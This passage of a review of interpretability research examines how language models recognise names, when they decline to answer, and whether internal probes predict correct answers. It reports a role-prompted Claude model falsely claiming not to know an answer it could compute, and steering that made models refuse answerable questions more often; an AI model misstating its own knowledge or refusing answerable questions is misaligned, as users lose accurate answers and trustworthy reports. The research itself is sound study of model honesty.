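The best evidence about exposure comes from comparing PLLuM with the models its developers started from. The architecture, the size and the tokens stay the same, and the Polish training is the main difference:

| Original model | Correlation before | Correlation after Polish training |
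|---|---|---|
| Mistral-NeMo 12B | 0.102 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.193 | 0.359 |

The names were spelled the same in both measurements, so a fixed property of the strings can't explain the increase. The result is consistent with the idea that training on more text about Polish people makes the signal follow their popularity, but it doesn't show that the score for a particular name rises because that name occurred more often. Nobody counted how often each of the 1,200 names occurred in the added text. Training on Polish also changes many other things, including how well the model handles Polish names in general, and the developers' chat fine-tuning may have contributed to the increase.

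### Why page views are only a proxy

Page views measure how often people look something up, which need not match how often others write about it. Brzezinka's counts also cover a recent twelve-month period, after the models' training data ends. A footballer who became famous last year would have many views but few mentions in the training data. Counting the languages in which Wikipedia has an article about each entity gave practically the same results, but this also measures public attention rather than how often the entity appears in the training data.

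Researchers can check Wikipedia page views, the proxy, against real training counts for a few models, such as the OLMo family, whose developers publish all of the training data. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, searched OLMo's 7.4 trillion training tokens for people, places, organizations, works of art and products. From 5,000 entities of each type, they kept the 200 with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest. Page views and training counts had a rank correlation of 0.76 across all the entities they kept. The correlation was 0.41 within the frequent group and 0.10 within the rare group, and it was zero for rare people.

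The high overall figure is partly due to leaving out entities in the middle of the range, which raises the correlation between any two related measures. The low figure for rare entities is partly due to the narrow range of their counts. Even so, if a model's familiarity score ranked names exactly by how often they occurred in training, its correlation with page views would still be only about 0.10 among names like the rare ones in OLMo's data. Brzezinka found about the same correlation in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. Most Polish writers and villages are probably rare in those models' training data, so the low correlations are compatible with a signal that closely follows exposure.

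Page views also correlate with how predictable a name is as text. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) computes the average log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of a name, without any question around it. If a name has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01, the average of their natural logarithms is (−2.3 − 4.6)/2, or about −3.5. Over 22 models, this figure had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with page views. The paper presents this as a sign that page views are a good measure of familiarity. Because of the same correlation, a probe that only detected predictable names would also produce a popularity gradient.

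Even an accurate count of one name may be the wrong measure, because most entities have several names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often each name occurred with how often the entity occurred under any name. For an entity's standard name, the total predicts whether the model can recall facts about the entity, and the count of that name adds little. For alternative names, recall depends more on how often the name itself occurred. A model that has often read about a person under a nickname may therefore recall more when given the full name than the full name's count suggests.

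### Predicting real counts from a model's representations

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) used real counts to test whether measurements taken inside a model reveal roughly how often a term occurred in its training data. They studied two OLMo models, for which they searched about two trillion tokens of training text, and GPT-J, an older open model with its own public training set.

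Their measurements concern facts of the form subject, relation, object, for example "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". To get from the musician to the instrument, the model passes the subject's vector through many layers, and the calculation as a whole is complicated. For some relations, however, a much simpler one gives nearly the same result:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the vector at the subject in a middle layer, and o is the vector from which the model produces the next word. W is a table of weights and b is a fixed vector. Merullo and colleagues call this a linear relational embedding. The same W and b have to work for every musician.

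To find W and b for a relation, the researchers take eight examples. For each example, they make a table of how much a slight change in each number in s would change each number in o. W is the average of the eight tables, and b is the average of o − Ws. They then scale W up by a constant, because this procedure makes its effect too small.

Two tests show how good the approximation is. Faithfulness is how often the formula gives the same word as the full model. To test causality, the researchers run the formula backwards to work out what change to the vector for Miles Davis should make the answer "guitar". They then make that change and check whether the model answers "guitar".

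Causality was higher for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training data. In OLMo 7B, the correlation between causality and the average number of joint occurrences was 0.82, and causality was consistently above 0.9 once that average reached about 1,000. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo 1B. The OLMo thresholds held even early in training, so the number of occurrences seems to matter more than when they come. But a model can know a fact without such a simple representation. Given five examples, OLMo 7B could name the right constellation for 84% of stars, although star and constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average and causality was 0.44.

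The researchers then used the measurements to predict counts. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on measurements from some relations and tested it on a relation it had not seen. As a baseline, they gave another random forest only the log-probability of the correct answer and the model's accuracy on the question. They needed this baseline because models might simply be more confident about common terms. A prediction counted as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count, so for a term with 5,000 occurrences, any prediction from 500 to 50,000 was correct.

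By this standard, predictions based on measurements from inside OLMo were correct about 70% of the time for the object of a fact, roughly 30 percentage points better than the baseline. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 8, compared with about 67 for the baseline. Predictions of how often the subject and object occurred together were little better than always guessing the average.

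They also trained the predictor on one model and applied it to the other, correcting only for the total amount of training text. The shares of correct predictions for objects were:

| Predictor's input | Trained on OLMo, tested on GPT-J | Trained on GPT-J, tested on OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Linear relational embeddings | 65% | 49% |
| Likelihood and accuracy only | 42% | 41% |
| None (always predicts the average) | 31% | 41% |

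The first column is a clear success. In the second, the advantage of 8 points is smaller than the variation between runs. Some of the individual predictions for GPT-J also show how far off the method can be:

| Fact | Predicted count of the object | True count |
|---|---|---|
| Menangle Park is in Australia | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 |
| People in Brazil speak Portuguese | 845,406 | 561,005 |
| Arcturus is in the constellation Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 |
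| Prince William's mother is Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 |
| Prince Harry's mother is Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 |

The last two rows are for the same name, but their counts differ by a factor of more than 40 depending on which son one asks about, so the count is a poor basis for a claim about a single name.

This is still better evidence than Brzezinka's that activations carry information about exposure, because it uses actual counts and compares them with the model's confidence. But Merullo and colleagues measure how the model connects two things it has read about, whereas a familiarity probe reads one name before any answer. Their method also needs a correct answer to test, and they used only terms that occurred more than once, so it can't show whether an invented or very obscure name was absent from the training data. They don't claim that frequency causes the simple representations,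 since showing that would require retraining models on altered data.

### What the letters of a name give away

The probe might instead respond to how a name looks. Brzezinka tested this with classifiers that had no access to the language model. The best one used character n-grams, short runs of letters such as the Polish surname ending "wicz". It separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.786, while the probes reached 0.86 to 0.93. Length or token count alone gave at most 0.61.

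So the letters explain much of the result, though apparently not all of it. Brzezinka describes 0.786 as a ceiling on what the form of a name can contribute, which seems too strong, because the figure reflects only what one simple classifier could learn from this set of names. A language model was trained on far more Polish and may detect that a surname is unusual for a region or that a first name went out of fashion a century ago. Brzezinka acknowledges that the invented names do not match the real ones in letter patterns, how common their parts are, or how plausible they are as Polish words. Galeone and colleagues found with names like Norlandia that unusual tokens are detectable even before the model's first layer.

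The form of the question is easier to rule out. In a separate experiment on four Bielik and two Gemma-4 models, Brzezinka kept the Polish names but asked "Who is…?" in English instead of Polish. Probes trained on questions in one language kept 96 to 101% of their AUROC on questions in the other, where a figure above 100% means the probe did slightly better in the new language. When the test also used new names, the Bielik probes still kept 98 to 100%, but the Gemma-4 probes kept only 74 to 93%. Asking in English did not improve how well Gemma-4 separated the names, so its weaker results probably come from the names and not from trouble with Polish questions.

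Because the names stayed the same, this experiment can't show whether the probe responds to a name's spelling or to what the model knows about the person or thing named. Wording can also affect a probe's results. In the first Bielik study, a probe trained on "What is…?" questions about cities reached only 0.64 on "Who is…?" questions about athletes in the 7B model. Even when the question was the same for both, transfer from cities to writers was weaker than in the other direction, at 0.82 to 0.98.

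The contrast between famous and obscure names is the best argument against the spelling explanation, since all of these names are real. The first study also found a pattern in Gemma-4 that spelling would not easily produce. The measures of concentration separated famous from invented cities and writers with AUROCs of 0.92 to 1.00, but only 0.66 to 0.87 for athletes and musicians. Many of the famous athletes and musicians are known mainly in Poland, and Gemma-4 gave little correct information about them. The signal was weaker where the model had less knowledge, although all of the famous names were well known to Polish readers.

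### Controls that would separate the explanations

Brzezinka suggests testing real entities from after the training cutoff, as Ferrando and colleagues did with new songs. A probe should score these entities like invented names if the signal reflects exposure, and like other real names if it reflects how natural a name looks. *AgREE* (2025), a paper on filling gaps in databases, collected 332 such entities from Wikidata. They came into existence between January and May 2025, after the cutoff of the model it tested.

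The comparison should be between older and newer names in the same model, because newer models differ from older ones in more than their data. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models about people listed as contributors to the technical report on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. Models whose training data ended before the report recognized 1% of them, and later models recognized 12%. This increase is not good evidence of an effect of exposure, because recognition of comparison groups whose names had been public for longer rose by 35 percentage points between the same earlier and later models. Recognition of contributors to the document that accompanied GPT-5 did not rise at all. Li and Shi judged recognition by whether the answer contained a specific correct fact, so they could have missed an effect on the activations. Appearing once in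 a long list of contributors may also be too little exposure to have a detectable effect.

Better invented names would also help. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) pairs real items with invented ones that are similar in letter patterns, number of tokens and predictability, and discards any invented item that one of the tested models claims to recognize. Real names that might sound invented to an English speaker, such as that of the country Vanuatu, are useful too, and Galeone and colleagues included ten such names in a test of refusals. A probe that measures exposure should rank Vanuatu above a plausible but invented town name.

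A model with a fully searchable training set allows a more direct check. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a model trained only on synthetic text that other models had generated from a chosen set of articles. The researchers selected 600 entities outside that set, with about the same page views and the same share of people as those inside it. The model declined to answer about 67% of the time for entities outside the set but only 20% for those inside. OLMoE, a model trained on ordinary web text, declined for 7% of the outside entities, so they were not especially obscure. With popularity held roughly constant, the model's training data made a large difference to how often it declined. Nobody has reported familiarity-probe results for this model. *LMEnt* (2025) provides other suitable models, whose training data marks which entity each passage mentions, so researchers don't have to rely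 on string matching.

The most convincing test would control how often the model sees each name in training. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) did this for a different question, by continuing the training of existing models on sentences about 100 invented people. It varied how often each person appeared with one institution or another but kept the total number of sentences per person the same. The models came to prefer the more frequent pairing, strongly in Ministral and only slightly in Llama. A test of familiarity would instead vary the total, giving some invented people no sentences, others ten and others a thousand, with names assigned at random. Spelling and real-world fame would then not differ systematically between the groups, so any rise in the probe's score would be an effect of the added exposure.

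## How does recognition become an answer or an admission of ignorance?

If a model's activations mark Michael Jordan as familiar and Michael Batkin as unfamiliar, later layers still have to turn that difference into words. The experiments on Gemma 2 tested only parts of that process. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced more of it, from the tokens of a name to the first word of the reply, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their main finding is that in a conversation this model declines by default, and recognizing a name switches that default off, so the model does not need to detect that a name is unfamiliar in order to decline.

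### Tracing a single reply

An SAE shows which features are active but not how one feature affects another. The perceptron steps in between are hard to follow because most of their neurons respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore built a replacement model, a copy of Claude in which a separate network called a cross-layer transcoder replaces those neurons. The transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to reproduce what the perceptron steps compute, and each of its features can write to several layers. The one for Claude has 30 million features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in a companion paper and apply it to an 18-layer model.

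The copy doesn't match Claude exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add a correction wherever its activations differ from Claude's. They reuse Claude's attention patterns unchanged. They can then draw an attribution graph for that prompt, in which the nodes are features and each arrow shows how much one feature raises or lowers another. The full graph is too large to read, so they keep only the most important parts and group features with related meanings by hand.

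An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues test it by raising or lowering a group of features in Claude itself and observing what changes. The technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so any effects before that layer will match the graph whether or not the hypothesis is right. They therefore give most weight to changes in Claude's output.

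### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

When its input isn't formatted as a conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text. After "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball" and a short description of the game. Such a sentence usually ends with a sport in the training data, so guessing one is reasonable. But when a user asked which sport Batkin plays, the model apologized and said it could not find a definitive record of him.

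To explain the apology, the researchers traced its first token. The graph contains two competing pathways:

1. Features related to sports activate others that promote the name of a sport.
2. Meanwhile, features that are active in almost any conversation with the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. These are typically active when the assistant questions the premise of a question or says that it lacks information.
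3. The tokens of "Michael Batkin", together with a general feature for first names, activate "unfamiliar name" features. These strengthen the "can't answer" features.
4. The "can't answer" features promote the start of "I apologize", and their effect outweighs that of the sports features.

The format of a conversation is enough to activate the "can't answer" features, so the second step does not depend on Batkin. The third step also seems to happen by default, because a first name alone helps activate the "unfamiliar name" features. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the model treats any name as unfamiliar unless something indicates otherwise.

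Asked the same question about Michael Jordan, Claude answered "Basketball". The researchers traced the "can't answer" features rather than the answer, and found all of them inactive or weaker than before. Features specific to Jordan had activated more general "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features. The Jordan features also promoted the word "basketball", while the word "sport" added support by promoting sports in general.

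A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how the same default can lead to both replies:

| Effect on the "can't answer" features | Batkin | Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation format | +3 | +3 |
| Unfamiliar-name features | +2 | 0 |
| Known-entity and known-answer features | 0 | −3 |
| Total | 5 | 0 |

Recognition lowers the total in two ways here. It removes the contribution of the unfamiliar-name features, and it also counteracts the default directly.

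### Andrej Karpathy and Josh Batson

If recognizing a name suppresses the refusal, a model could answer a question about a person it recognizes even when it lacks the fact the user asks for. Lindsey and colleagues found such a case. When they asked Claude to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a co-author of the study, Claude apologized and said that it could not confidently name a paper by him.

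The graph for Batson looks much like the one for Batkin. The conversation format and two features for unfamiliar names activated the "can't answer" features. None of the known-answer features from the Jordan question were active. For Karpathy, several known-answer and known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. They suppressed the features that would have led to a refusal.

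The label "known answer" therefore overstates what these features represent. In the Karpathy case, they were active even though the model did not answer correctly. They seem to represent an expectation that the model will be able to answer, which may depend largely on how familiar the name is. Once the refusal is suppressed, a famous paper from the right field is a plausible guess. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows.

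### Changing the features by hand

The researchers tested this account by changing groups of features while Claude processed the four questions:

| Question about | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | Known-answer and known-entity features raised | Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Batson | Known-answer features raised | Claude made up an answer, and the effect grew with the strength of the change |
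| Karpathy | Known-answer and known-entity features lowered | Claude eventually refused |
| Jordan | Known-answer features lowered | Claude sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan | Unfamiliar-name features raised | Claude still did not refuse |

The Karpathy result is the most informative, because the hallucination occurred naturally and the researchers reversed it by weakening the features they thought had caused it. The Batkin result shows that the known-answer features don't themselves contain the answer. Strengthening them removed the refusal, but Claude had no information about Batkin's sport and named one more or less at random.

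The last row fits less well with the graph, where unfamiliar-name features promote refusal. Raising them should have made Claude decline to answer about Jordan. One possible reason it didn't is that the known-answer features still suppressed the "can't answer" features directly, as in the calculation above. In Gemma 2, by contrast, Ferrando and colleagues could cause refusals to questions about well-known names by adding the unknown-entity direction.

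As with Gemma, the size of the intervention is a problem. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features by amounts quite large compared with their ordinary activations. They conclude that the features and connections they found are only part of the mechanism.

The choice of examples also limits the conclusions. The attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Four questions can show that such a circuit exists in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not how many of the model's refusals or hallucinations it explains.

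The transcoder may also misrepresent how the model computes its answer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* applies one to a small artificial network whose computation is known exactly. The transcoder reproduced the network's behavior but represented a computation of several steps as a sum of single steps. If the same thing happened with Claude, the direct arrow from the conversation format to the "can't answer" features could hide intermediate steps. The effects on Claude's replies would still hold, because the researchers measured them in the original model.

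### Saying "I don't know" for other reasons

A model can say it doesn't know something because of the role it has been given, as well as because the subject is unfamiliar. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was instructed to be a preschool student. Asked for the square root of 27, the model said that it did not know and suggested playing with blocks. It correctly answered 3√3 when it was given no role or was told to be a graduate student.

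The attribution graph connects "preschool student" to features for young children and for playing the part of a child, which strengthen the "I don't know" features. A feature for hard problems also contributes, but it was also active for the graduate student, so it isn't enough to cause a refusal on its own. When the preschooler had to find the square root of 25, this feature was inactive and the model answered. When the researcher increased the feature's activation on that question, the model became more likely to decline.

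In this preliminary result from a single graph, the instructions changed the model's claims about its knowledge, but presumably not its ability to calculate the root. A claim of ignorance can therefore result from the role the model is playing, even when it has the knowledge.

### Is refusal the default in other models?

Several groups have rebuilt the tracing method for other models. An overview on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate attribution graphs, covers work by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations on models including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. The researchers reproduced many of the original findings, though the behaviors they studied in these small models were often simpler than those in Claude. They also note that each graph shows how a model handled one prompt, not a general procedure. These replications are stronger evidence for the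 method than for the refusal circuit.

Gemma 2 2B seems to use a shared mechanism for different ways of declining to answer. Che and Li sorted its replies to 400 questions about unknown entities, with and without the published steering toward "unknown". Steering raised the number of replies that expressed uncertainty from 52 to 116, and the number that rejected the entity or the premise from 43 to 105. Claude's "can't answer" features also cover both kinds of reply. Without steering, Gemma declined only a third of the questions, so any default toward refusal it may have is often too weak to stop it from answering.

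Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found what looks like the opposite order of events in ten chat models from five families. They used questions that have no definite answer, or whose answer was missing from the accompanying text. Just before the reply begins, a model gives every token a score, and they computed

margin = (highest score of a token that starts an answer) − (highest score of a token that starts an admission of ignorance)

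For example, if "The" scores 14 and "Unfortunately" scores 11, the margin is 3 and the model is about to answer. A negative margin means it is about to decline. The sign of the margin matched the model's full reply in about 98% of cases.

Because the residual stream is a sum, the researchers could split the margin into the contributions of individual attention heads and perceptron steps. Over roughly the first 80% of the layers, these contributions increasingly favored answering, even on questions that the model went on to decline. In the cases that ended in a refusal, the total fell sharply only after that point. On average, the margin stayed positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models first move toward answering and then correct this late, and often too weakly.

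They also looked for the parts of each model that make the most difference to this decision. In the typical model these were about 5% of all attention heads and perceptron steps. Strengthening the parts that promote refusal, by a factor of up to three, had these effects on average:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions that the model was about to answer | 29.6% | 19.7% |
| Answerable questions that it was about to decline | 32.0% | 41.5% |

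The models became more cautious, but their useful answers decreased by about the same amount. Even with the output of these parts multiplied by 1,000, the models tried to answer some of the unanswerable questions.

These results do not necessarily contradict the circuit in Claude. Nguyen and colleagues measured what each part adds directly to the scores of the output tokens. A "can't answer" feature in a middle layer may affect those scores only through later layers, and this method would then attribute the effect to the later layers. Their questions were also unanswerable for reasons other than an unfamiliar name. The parts they identified do not have entirely separate roles either. Removing the parts labeled as promoting answers mostly turned refusals into answers, the reverse of what the label suggests.

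Claude guessed a sport for Batkin when the conversation format was absent, so if refusal is a default, developers must have created it in fine-tuning. Galeone and colleagues provide some evidence about this step in Gemma 2 2B. They measured how far the model's activations extend along a direction that promotes cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The". Real things scored about 23 units higher than invented ones in the base model, but about 50 units lower in the chat version.

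This is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning connects unfamiliarity to caution. But the chat version still made up answers about invented things roughly 70% of the time, so the connection was too weak to determine the reply. In the same study, Llama 3.2 1B refused to answer questions about all the invented names, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused for about 40% of them. Kazei likewise concluded that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default, whereas Llama 3.2 3B behaves more like Claude, and attributed the difference to post-training.

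Refusal rates alone can't show what happens inside a model, partly because they depend on the instructions. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of entity knowledge, instructs every model to say it cannot answer if it does not know the entity well enough. A model that declines may simply be following this instruction.

Abstention rates also differ widely among current models. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight of them on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with the option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the choices, the Claude models abstained on 36 to 49% of the questions and the Gemini models on about 6%. OpenAI's models had both the lowest and the highest rates. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol almost never abstained, while ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of the questions.

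Much of this abstention had little to do with whether a correct choice was available. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear for just two of the eight models. A default toward refusal could explain a high rate like Claude's, but so could learning to abstain on difficult scientific questions.

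## Does a familiar name mean that the answer will be right?

Claude recognized the name Andrej Karpathy and then credited him with a paper he did not write. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) examined how common such errors are and whether a model's activations distinguish them from correct answers. It concluded that activations mainly show whether the model is recalling something about a name, not whether the answer is right.

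The paper's illustration is Barack Obama, whose name often occurs near "Chicago", where he lived, taught law and began his political career. A model that has learned this association can use it to say correctly where Obama taught. The same association can also lead it to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is wrong because he was born in Honolulu. The paper's example of a correct completion, that Obama studied in Chicago, is also an error of this kind. In both the correct and the incorrect case, the model recognizes the name and retrieves stored information about the person. It has little to retrieve for an obscure name such as Brenda Johnston, so if it says that she was born in Portland, it might have said the same about almost anyone.

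### Sorting wrong answers by their dependence on the name

The experiment used 12,293 unfinished sentences based on Wikidata, each about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Cheang and colleagues gave them to two open base models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and checked the completions against the recorded answers.

For each wrong answer, they ran the model again but blocked attention to the tokens of the name, so that information about the person could not reach the end of the sentence. If the answer had depended on the name, the probabilities of the possible next words should change a lot. The researchers measured this change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the set of probabilities before blocking, Q the set after it, and M the average of the two, then

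JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if P and Q have no possible word in common. If all other words are counted as one, and blocking Obama's name lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.8 to 0.1, the divergence is about 0.40. It is about 0.001 if blocking Brenda Johnston's name lowers the probability of "Portland" from 0.10 to 0.08.

The researchers used the average divergence of the correct answers as the cutoff. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it was above the cutoff and an unassociated one if it was not:

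| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

About one in six errors was associated in LLaMA, and about one in seven in Mistral. These shares depend on a somewhat arbitrary cutoff, since some correct answers also fall below the average for correct answers. The method also selects associated errors for their resemblance to correct answers, so finding that the two look alike inside the model is partly circular. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, so they also corrupted the activations at the name and at the end of the sentence. Both changes strongly affected correct answers and associated errors but had much less effect on unassociated errors.

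Associated errors become more common as names become more popular. These are the results for LLaMA in the lowest and highest of three groups by Wikipedia page views:

| Popularity | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| High | 52% | 14% | 34% |

A familiar name makes a correct answer far more likely, but the associated share of the remaining errors rises from about 1% to 29%. People probably ask more about well-known names than obscure ones, so associated errors may be more common in ordinary use than in the experiment as a whole.

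### What detectors and refusal training pick up

Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to separate correct answers from each kind of error, using 1,000 examples of each for training and 200 for testing. The AUROCs for LLaMA were:

| Detector's input | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
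| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views, in the last row, use no information from inside the model, yet they detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do. Much of what the probes detect could therefore be how famous a person is. Fame doesn't help to detect associated errors, which mostly concern people the model knows something about.

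At a threshold of 0.5, the detector that reads the last token caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers. For associated errors, the figures were 60% and 32%. Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree also works less well for associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.62 compared with 0.84 for unassociated ones. If a model has a strong association between Obama and Chicago, it will tend to output "Chicago" every time, so the samples agree even when that answer is wrong.

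Refusal training had the same weakness. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to decline 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 others that it had answered correctly. On new questions, it declined 82% of those with unassociated errors, 28% of those with associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. The training therefore did not help the model distinguish associated errors from correct answers. When the researchers trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions with such errors. The training was a single pass through only 2,000 examples, and more data might have improved the result.

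The first version of *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025) concluded that models do not encode truthfulness in their internal states at all. The revised version says that these states "mainly" reflect recall. The weaker claim fits the results better, because an AUROC of 0.69 is poor for a detector but clearly above chance.

### Errors despite knowing the facts

Cheang and colleagues worked with associations the models already had. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created associations of known strength. They generated profiles of 20,000 invented people and trained small models on half of them. A person's surname determined an attribute such as birth city with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but most, including linear probes, failed by ρ = 0.9. Refusal training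 also became less effective as ρ rose, and increasing the models from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help.

In this experiment, a surname alone could make a model confident about a person it had never encountered. The same may be true of some associated errors in Cheang and colleagues' data. Blocking attention to a name removes both stored information about the person and inferences from how the name sounds, so the method can't separate the two.

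Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models, using ordinary factual questions. They sorted the questions by how often the names in the question and the model's answer appear together in Wikipedia articles. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, most detectors were barely better than chance on the questions whose names appeared together most often. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 were more confident and more consistent when the names often appeared together. Some of that confidence is justified, since right answers also tend to appear alongside the names in a question.

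Associations can also lead a model to a wrong answer even when it knows the fact that rules that answer out. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes someone in terms that fit both scientists, then adds a fact that excludes one of them. In a simplified example, the choice is between Einstein and Fermi, and the description says the person did not formulate special relativity. The words "special relativity" make Einstein a more likely answer, even though the description rules him out.

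With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist in 23.9% of the questions. In 61% of those cases, it answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact for each scientist separately. More reasoning reduced its error rate to 6.2%, but reduced GPT-5.2's only from 11.8% to 10.3%. Errors almost disappeared when the prompt included profiles of both scientists. *HACK* (2025) likewise has a separate category for errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it can answer correctly.

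All the models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, so fame alone does not explain these errors. This is compatible with the popularity result above. A model must have some information about a name to make an associated error, but which wrong answer it gives depends on a specific link, such as the one between Obama and Chicago, rather than on how famous that answer is.

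### Estimating knowledge before there is a question

Earlier results on what activations reveal were more encouraging. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) used only a model's activations at a name to predict how many questions about that person or thing it would answer correctly. They gave the model the phrase "This document describes", followed by the name, and averaged the activations at the name's last token over three layers about three quarters of the way through the model. A simple probe converted this average into a score between 0 and 1.

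The probe was tested on names from a set of 3,472, with about five questions per name, in models such as Pythia and LLaMA2. Its score correlated with the model's accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with at most 0.32 for page views. A second version predicted what share of the claims in a generated biography would be correct, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.77 in the two models tested. Raw page views are a weak comparison because a few names have enormous counts. On a logarithmic scale, page views came close to the probe for one model's biographies (0.65 against 0.66), but the probe still did better in the other tests.

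Another experiment suggests that the probe's score follows what the model has stored, whether or not it can produce that information in an answer. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time. On average, the model's accuracy on that subject rose by 0.16 and the probe's score by 0.18. Accuracy on many other subjects fell. For 85 of them, it dropped from 0.50 to 0.24, but the score barely changed. Gottesman and Geva then copied the activations at the subject's name from a middle layer to one near the end of the model, skipping most of the fine-tuned layers. Accuracy returned almost to its original level, which showed that the model still had the information but its later layers had stopped using it.

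The probe runs on a name before any question, so it gives each name one score regardless of what is asked. It might predict that the model will get 55% of its facts about Napoleon right, but not whether it will correctly name the military academy he attended. One of the detectors that Cheang and colleagues tested used the same kind of activations, and its AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.65 are what one would expect from a measure of general knowledge about a person.

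In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) placed their probe later, after the whole question but before the answer, so it can take into account what the question asks. In models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, a probe trained on trivia questions predicted whether the coming answer would be right, including on other sets of factual questions. Its predictions were better than the models' stated confidence. However, the study did not separate associated errors from other errors.

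### Comparing answers to the same question

A probe can also read the question together with a proposed answer. *Inside-Out* used this method to test whether models hold facts that they don't state. For about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models. They added the correct answer if it was missing. They then measured knowledge of each fact as

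K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores above the wrong one) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer)

The score can come from the probe, or from something observable, such as the probability that the model generates the answer. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B produced these scores:

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probe's score |
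|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |

The probabilities order three of the eight pairs correctly, so K is 0.375, and the probe orders all eight correctly, so K is 1. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best observable score. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, largely because Llama did well when asked whether a proposed answer was true. Asking Llama to check an answer can therefore reveal some of the knowledge it fails to state.

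The name is the same in every pair, so the model's familiarity with it can't explain why one answer scores higher than another. The probe must be using something about the relationship between the name and the answer. The Volvo example also looks much like an associated error, because "B58" is strongly linked to BMW, but the activations still favored the right company.

But the practical gain was small. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. A perfect choice among the same answers would have reached 44.3%, so using the probe gave about a ninth of the possible improvement.

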